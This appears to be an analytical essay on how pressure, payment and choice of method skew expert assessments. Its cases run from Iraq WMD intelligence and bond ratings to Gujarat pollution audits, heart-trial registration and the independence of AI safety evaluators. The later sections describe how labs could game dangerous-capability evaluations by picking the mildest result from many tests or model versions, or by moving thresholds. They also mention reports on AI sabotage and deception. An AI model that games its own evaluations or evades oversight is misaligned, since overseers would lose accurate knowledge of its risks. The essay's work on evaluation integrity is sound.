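In September 2002, before voting on whether to authorise a war with Iraq, members of Congress asked the US intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* points out that Vice President Dick Cheney had already declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The agencies finished the estimate on 1 October and largely agreed with him. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.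 The Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) quotes a Senate inquiry's conclusion that the prewar assessments "either overstated or were not supported by" the evidence.

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper on the same subject. White House officials had first requested the paper in May. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two texts.

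| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some | Iraq has some, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department named as thinking they were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they were for conventional weapons |
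| Drones | Air Force footnote disputes that their main purpose was to carry chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" think they were probably for biological weapons |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable, with a State Department dissent | Probable, with no dissent |

The official in charge of the public paper told the committee he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know which agency's name the paper would carry. Other officials said they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public, because Iraq might learn which cover story the world would believe. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains every change. The drafters could have written, without using "we", that there was little specific information about the stockpile. A 1998 paper on the same subject had conveyed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably".

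That official was Pillar, who was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005. One of the best-known writers on indirect pressure was therefore responsible for a paper that lost its caveats, and his explanation had nothing to do with pressure. He may have been right about his own motives. But he writes in *The Perils of Politicization* that people make many such adjustments without noticing.

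### What the inquiries showed

Three official inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make them change their judgments on weapons. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, agreed in its *Report to the President* (2005). In Britain, Lord Butler's committee reported in 2004 that it had found no deliberate distortion, although it criticised the government for publishing a dossier that left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) reviews all three inquiries.

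The American inquiries relied mainly on what analysts told them, and no analyst said that pressure had changed the judgments. The investigators reasoned that if it had, the analysts would have known and would have said so when asked.

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people, and its chairman appealed repeatedly for analysts to come forward. Some reported pressure, but nobody reported changing a judgment about Iraq. In 2002 the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had looked into a complaint about a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. He told the committee that about six of the roughly 24 people he interviewed had mentioned pressure from the administration, and that several others had implied it. All of them denied that it had led them to conclusions they were uncomfortable with. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said that people "generally" understood which assessments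 the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, but he could not name one on Iraq that had changed as a result. Democrats on the committee declared a "major disagreement" with the Republicans over whether this amounted to pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

There is less reason to expect analysts who had given way to say so, because they would have been confessing to a serious breach of professional standards. Pillar notes that intelligence officers are reluctant to admit to politicisation because it seems the same as admitting that they lack integrity.

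The assumption that the analysts would have known is weaker still. Slate's *The Big Idea* complains that the commission counted only an explicit demand as politicisation and attributed everything else to tunnel vision. The commission did acknowledge that analysts "worked in an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". It also described how the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the department's own experts had concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium, and the evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was very thin. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that the department's position had "made sense politically". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites this passage against the commission's own conclusion.

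Critics also have evidence that does not depend on interviews. The October estimate was far more alarming than earlier ones, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) contends that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Carnegie's president, Jessica Mathews (2004), asked what else could explain a set of changes that all pointed to a graver threat. Other explanations are possible. Analysts had less information after United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The tubes and an informant code-named Curveball had since supplied what looked like new evidence of weapons. And after the attacks of September 2001, analysts were more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm.

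Jervis's test also counts against the critics. The CIA resisted the administration on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where the pressure was strongest, and told it what it wanted to hear on weapons, where the pressure was weaker. Jervis wrote that if politics had determined the assessments, they would have converged with the administration's preferences, but on Iraq and terrorism "they never did" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*).

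"Never" is slightly too strong. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism analysts produced a paper that was, according to its introductory note, "purposefully aggressive" in drawing connections between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The paper prompted the complaint to the ombudsman, who found nothing improper in it. Pillar also answers Jervis's comparison, arguing that an agency can take on only so many disputes. The arguments over al-Qaeda left analysts less willing to have another over weapons, where almost everybody already held the same belief and a slight push was enough.

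Drafts might settle this, though more interviews would not. If the analysts' first drafts were as confident as the published text, later pressure from reviewers cannot explain the confidence. If reviewers repeatedly removed expressions of doubt without new evidence, and seldom added them, the critics' case would be much stronger. The Senate committee asked for a draft of a September 2002 paper on Iraq and terrorism to see what Pentagon policy staff had changed. The CIA's director refused to provide it, and the agency said it had no clear record of who had suggested which changes.

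To separate the effects of pressure from those of shared belief, investigators would also need to look at analysts who saw similar evidence but had no reason to please the White House. Several foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also thought Iraq had some banned weapons, which suggests that shared belief explains much of the error. Records of how often managers sent back alarming drafts and reassuring ones would help too.

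Investigators can examine analysts' claims of pressure. In 2015, some 50 analysts at US Central Command formally complained that senior officials had changed their assessments of Islamic State, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed documents and emails, interviewed witnesses, and reported in 2017 that nobody had falsified intelligence, though many analysts sincerely believed that their superiors were distorting it. Analysts can therefore perceive pressure that isn't there, as well as miss pressure that is.

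Analysts probably reached their main conclusions about Iraq because they believed Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and the political climate probably led them and their managers to state those conclusions with too much confidence. Rovner (2012) argues that politics played a larger part, turning worst-case scenarios into the flawed estimates. The missing drafts might show which explanation is right.

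### Dissent, standards and the ombudsman

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment in 2002. It did not think Iraq's activities made a compelling case that the country was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, and it was right. A former office director there told the Senate committee that the bureau felt protected from politics and could "call it like they saw it". The same bureau had joined the Saigon agreement in 1967, so the formal right to dissent was not what made the difference.

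The protection was uneven even in 2002. That year one of the bureau's analysts objected to a passage on biological weapons in Cuba in a speech by John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control. The analyst said Bolton berated him and later asked to have him taken off the subject. His managers kept him in place but told him to avoid Bolton's office, and one called his phrase "does not concur" entirely inappropriate.

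Recorded dissent kept a correct judgment on file and later proved that it was possible to reach one from the evidence, but it had little effect on the decision. According to the Arms Control Association, Carl Ford, the bureau's head, told the Silberman-Robb commission that he had raised the possibility with senior officials before the invasion. Readers of the public paper did not learn that the bureau disagreed.

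Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies in December 2004, and new rules on analysis followed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier assessments. "Likely" must mean a probability of between 55% and 80%. The public paper on Iraq would have failed several of these requirements. But a reviewer can check whether a paper explains its uncertainty, but not whether its author would have written 75% instead of 58% under a different president. Both figures count as "likely". The directive also doesn't control which questions officials keep asking.

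The 2004 law also required the new director of national intelligence to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints of bias. The CIA's own ombudsman, a post created in 1992, had depended on what analysts were willing to tell him about themselves. The newer office has at least delivered an unwelcome finding, though it came two months after the election it concerned. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate that officials had politicised intelligence on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that agency leaders had delayed or altered analysis on Russia, and that some analysts had held back on China because they disliked the administration's policies.

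All of these safeguards were in place in April 2025, when the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. In March, President Trump had relied on the opposite claim to deport Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law. The assessment noted that the FBI partly disagreed. The New York Times reported that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion.

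In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. She also moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters. A spokesperson said the aim was "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Critics saw an attempt to make analysts follow the administration's line. The official explanation can be tested against Directive 203, because a biased assessment should break some of the directive's standards, and Gabbard's office could identify which ones.

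The safeguards may have helped the council keep its conclusion, but they did not protect its leaders. Whoever drafts the next assessment on Venezuela will know what happened to them. Betts notes that CIA analysts traditionally faced no career risk for contradicting policymakers, unlike analysts in policy departments such as Defense or State, but he thinks this protection now seems to have disappeared. On 22 August 2025, the day after Betts published, the Pentagon dismissed Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had produced a preliminary assessment that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did less damage than Trump claimed. The Pentagon did not publicly give that assessment as the reason.

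Betts suggests appointing intelligence chiefs from the opposing party, or giving them fixed terms like the FBI director's. However, a fixed term did not protect the FBI directors whom presidents dismissed in 1993 and 2017, before their ten years were up. Betts also thinks policymakers would tolerate disagreement better if less of it leaked, though he doubts that leaks will stop. But greater secrecy would have prevented the public from comparing the Venezuela assessment with the president's claim.

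### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Four unnamed sources told the magazine that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left partly for this reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies one of them as Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

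OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

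The complaint in these accounts is about which studies appear, and none includes an allegation that anyone changed a number. The team's position in the company makes the complaint plausible. Its head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose background is in political damage control. Intelligence agencies have the same problem when they report to the people who must promote a policy. An economist who can study either the time that ChatGPT saves or the jobs that it replaces can guess that the paper on time savings will have the easier review. The team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which may be accurate.

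Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, had already made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024, giving the limits on publishing as one of his reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that the economists had belonged to his team until the company broke it up. Brundage attributed the limits to OpenAI's prominence, which meant that too many people reviewed its publications from too many angles. That could be ordinary corporate caution. OpenAI could answer the accusation by listing the studies its economists have proposed since 2024 and what happened to each. If it had dropped as many flattering projects as unflattering ones, the charge of advocacy would look weak.

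Like economic researchers at AI companies, the people who test whether a model is dangerous know what their employer hopes to find. No leading lab is known to routinely publish their disagreements, and a system card normally gives a single judgment on behalf of the company. Anthropic came closest in October 2025, when it released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with a review by an internal team whose job is to challenge arguments like those in the report.

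Labs have reason to be wary of publishing a dissent, because it would be useful to anyone suing the company if the model later caused harm. Testing teams are also small enough for colleagues to identify a dissenter, who may not feel safe after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A lab could make dissenters harder to identify by reporting only how many of its testers disagreed with the final judgment and why. This information would need to be in the summary of the system card, which ministers and journalists are more likely to read than the rest.

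## Evaluators paid or chosen by those they evaluate

A lab can skew its outside evaluations by no longer hiring evaluators whose reports it dislikes, without threatening anyone or hinting at the answer it wants. Suppose that half the evaluators in a market are strict and report a serious problem in 60% of their assessments, while the other half are lenient and report one in 20%. All of them are honest, they disagree only about what counts as serious, and their standards never change. A lab picks one at random and keeps it until it gives a bad report, then draws a new one at random from the whole market, and so on. In the long run, the lab will have a lenient evaluator three-quarters of the time, and the share of its assessments that report a serious problem will fall from 40% to 30%.

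Distortion in the strict sense begins only when evaluators notice which of them keep their contracts. A firm with salaries to pay may give a client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding, and its staff can sincerely believe the finding was borderline.

Concern for reputation discourages leniency, since a report from a firm that passes everybody is worth little once readers find out. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), the usual worry about bond ratings is that payment by the client distorts them to the extent that fear of losing their reputation, or of official penalties, fails to deter the agencies.

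### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

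S&P's ratings alone would have been weak evidence, because 1974 was a year of recession and high oil prices, and the bonds companies issued afterwards may have been safer or riskier than before. But anything that changed the bonds should have moved Moody's ratings too. A lasting difference between the agencies, such as stricter analysts at S&P, would not have vanished in 1974. That leaves something that changed only at S&P around then, and the payment rule is the obvious candidate.

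A second result makes it less likely that ratings rose because S&P changed something else that summer. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain. A general loosening of standards would have raised the other ratings too. The average rise was small, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

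Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and attributed the higher ratings to better information. Companies may show more of their confidential accounts to an agency they are paying. If so, S&P's analysts had new evidence, and the rise would not count as distortion. Leniency and better information are hard to separate for weak companies, because they gain most from a lenient rating and private information would reveal most about them. The link with fees fits leniency better. On balance, the 1974 switch is strong evidence that the payment rule changed the ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them less accurate.

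Research on later ratings points more clearly to bias. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two examples from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that when one agency rated complex bundles of debt, the internal team monitoring the ratings judged more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings differed most for companies that could bring a lot of business to the agency that charged issuers.

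Charging investors instead would not remove the problem, because an investor who already owns a bond also wants it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates over a false report.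 But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a typical plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
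- They paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

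The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' findings with the engineers' under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and they put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the engineers' readings would have shown the same cluster, so the cluster came from the auditors.

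The results for all eight air and water pollutants together were as follows.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit (difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports, and not by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the engineers' checks showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

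Max Bazerman and colleagues argued earlier that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, but they spent about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works beside a lab's staff for months may form stronger loyalties.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in more than 70% of cases where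 a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was only slightly too high. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations, because the effect comes partly from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Duflo and colleagues think those extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

Nobody can say which of the four parts was responsible. The researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay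 began, which suggests that this part mattered. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the second year. There is no reason to expect a central fund alone to produce the full reduction in false reports.

### METR's access and FrontierMath's funding

METR has avoided part of this problem because labs don't pay it, so they can't reward a mild report with a bigger fee. But METR depends on the labs for access, which gives them much the same leverage that paying fees gives a commercial auditor's clients.

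Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe the same pressure across the field in *Frontier AI Auditing*, writing that assessors may avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their access to future models. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators are partly describing their own position. According to the paper, evaluators usually test a model through the same kind of interface that customers use, often over days or a few weeks before launch, and under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Anthropic has since given a METR team much deeper access, however.

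Personal ties can matter as well as money. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose financial relationships and imposing a waiting period on people who move between labs and auditors.

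The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, showed the problems that can arise when an evaluator doesn't disclose its funder. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, published the benchmark of very hard, unpublished problems in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement. In January 2025 it emerged that several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

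Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set for independent testing. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced its result for a different version of the model, with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems, so Epoch's result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

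There is no evidence that OpenAI's money changed a question or a score. But the money gave OpenAI an advantage over other labs, and the contract kept outsiders from asking about it when the result came out. OpenAI also had reason to want a high score, because FrontierMath measures ability rather than danger.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord with the White House that included a promise to bring in outside auditors. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Each company chooses its own auditor and, as "hire" implies, pays it. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their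 work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This arrangement is weaker than the one that failed in Gujarat, where the law required an audit, the state certified the auditors, and no firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether they work. It could also limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

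Well-known auditors might resist pressure better than small firms in Gujarat did, because they have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but they say recent American history suggests that reputation is not enough without official oversight. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish bad work. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require this.

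That reform took the choice of auditor away from a listed company's managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The AI companies could do the same without new legislation. Under the accord, each aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Management may already have picked the auditor by then, but the committee could insist on approving any decision to replace the auditor or narrow its work. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because directors still have a duty to the company.

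### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The day before the companies signed the accord, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse in a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. The clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditing firms, and it would choose which firm audits each lab instead of leaving that choice to the lab. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

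The proposal closely resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat experiment, in which someone other than the plant chose the auditor and a common fund paid for the audit. The memo's four recommendations don't include repeat checks or pay for accuracy, though a clearinghouse that oversees auditors could introduce both. Leaving them out would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether assignment and pooled payment would have worked in Gujarat on their own.

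The weakest point is that the fees are optional. In Gujarat the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet between 26% and 36% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Some said they were not eligible. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were staying out. A lab that can leave the clearinghouse after a harsh report keeps much of the power the clearinghouse was meant to take away. Congress could make participation compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy AI systems from labs that stay out. Brundage and colleagues favour the second approach.

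A federal body also creates a new source of pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions, including the one in Rebecca Slaughter's case, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. In response, they propose that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. But if a president could dismiss the head of the clearinghouse at will, the White House could influence which auditor goes to which lab. Assigning auditors randomly by a published procedure would limit this influence. An official could then interfere only by openly breaking the procedure or by changing the list of accredited firms, so that list would also need protection.

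There are other ways to separate evaluators from the lab's money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests an independently managed fund with set criteria for who qualifies as an assessor, and warns that funding alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by regulators, business customers or insurers. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer pays only for losses its policy covers, and a catastrophe could easily exceed any policy's limit or fall under an exclusion. Their paper does not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. It does recommend a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

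Even a randomly assigned auditor with no financial ties to the lab would depend on what the lab discloses, so an honest report could still rest on incomplete evidence. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second for the leading labs in the near term. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

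### The shortage of evaluators

All these plans assume there are enough evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people outside the labs, including those in government institutes, work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced models. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. *Ecosystem requirements*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, had already quoted a warning of a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply.

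Specialisation makes the shortage worse. SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Apollo concentrates on deception by AI models. If only one organisation is competent to run a test, a clearinghouse will assign the same one every time. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, but it had to cover hundreds of plants, whereas only six companies have signed the accord. Assignment can also help when the pool is small. Even with two qualified evaluators, a lab that could not choose between them could not drop the stricter one.

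Labs can usually do without an audit at present, so the scarcity of evaluators does not give evaluators the upper hand. A shortage can also become an excuse for avoiding evaluation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluation, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. If a company decides who is qualified, it can reject every assessor it fears, so a regulator or accrediting body should make that decision.

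Some of the work does not require rare skills. Desai distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls and records. An ordinary audit firm could check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, whether anyone changed the threshold afterwards and whether the system card matches the internal results. A specialist group could then concentrate on the model. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do.

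The objection is strongest against rules that would exclude people with past ties to a lab. Many of the best evaluators learned their skills at a lab, and a long ban on moving between labs and auditors would shrink a small field further. A narrower rule would exclude fewer evaluators. Former OpenAI employees could assess Anthropic or Google immediately but would have to wait a year or two before assessing OpenAI, and they would have to sell any shares they held in the companies they assessed. This rule would not address bias from friendships across the industry or from evaluators' hopes of being hired by a lab later.

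More funding could enlarge the field over time, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy on the industry could support a substantial expansion. But evaluators also need practice on unreleased models and confidential records, and for now they can get that practice only if a lab grants them access.

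## Choosing the method, the threshold and the burden of proof

Even an independent evaluator has to use someone's definition of a dangerous result. In the hypothetical biological test described earlier, the model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly, and the lab's threshold was 60%. The lab could have kept its launch date without deleting any questions, either by running four other tests of biological knowledge and basing its decision on the most reassuring one, or by revising its safety framework to raise the threshold to 65%.

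It could also have changed who bore the burden of proof. With only 100 questions, a score of 62% is compatible with a true ability of about 52% to 71%. This evidence is too weak for a lab to show that its model is below 60%, or for a critic to show that it is above 60%, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses, even though both accept the same score.

Pre-commitment means fixing the method, the threshold or the publication date before anyone knows the result. Medical researchers have tried it on a large scale.

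### Heart trials before and after registration

A drug trial can measure dozens of outcomes, from deaths to blood pressure. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug tested on 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can therefore often report a success. This is harder now that researchers must declare their main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

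In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
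| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier share.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. About the same proportion of later trials used a placebo (64%, compared with 60% before), so the drugs were not being tested against stronger alternatives. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have led to more positive results. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to dismiss, because they left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most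 of the earlier ones. For these reasons, they do not claim that registration caused the fall.

Differences in the outcomes measured explain little of the fall in successes. The earlier trials did more often use an outcome that is easier to change than the risk of death, such as weight or the width of an artery (on a rough count, 16 of the 30 did, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones). But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other illness, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

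The dates are a bigger problem. The registry opened in February 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before that year. Their researchers registered them after work had begun, in some cases probably near its end. Registration could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the last moment, but it cannot have determined how they designed these trials. The study is therefore better evidence of how much freedom researchers gain by choosing an outcome late than of how much registration contributed to the fall.

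It also doesn't show who wanted the positive results. A researcher may choose a flattering outcome to please a sponsor or get into a better journal, or out of sincere enthusiasm for the drug. Registration helps in all three cases because it removes the choice, so nobody has to prove a motive.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI developers have a similar freedom when they can test many versions of a model and publish one score. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, users choose between answers from two anonymous models, and the site converts their votes into scores. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

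In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions from a model family with an average score of 1200 raised the published score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of its votes against the lower-scoring one. A developer that submits a single version can therefore rank below a rival whose models are worse on average.

Part of that gain may be genuine, because if the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score is likely to be one of the better ones. The Arena's operators defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. The rest of the gain is luck, and scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove it. Readers can't estimate how large that part is unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

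A lab testing whether a model is dangerous could try 20 versions and report only the mildest result, even if it later sold a slightly different version. A registry for AI evaluations would therefore have to list every version tested, as well as the method and the threshold.

### How the labs revised their safety frameworks

A safety framework commits a lab to thresholds before it has a model that reaches them, but the lab can rewrite the framework whenever it likes.

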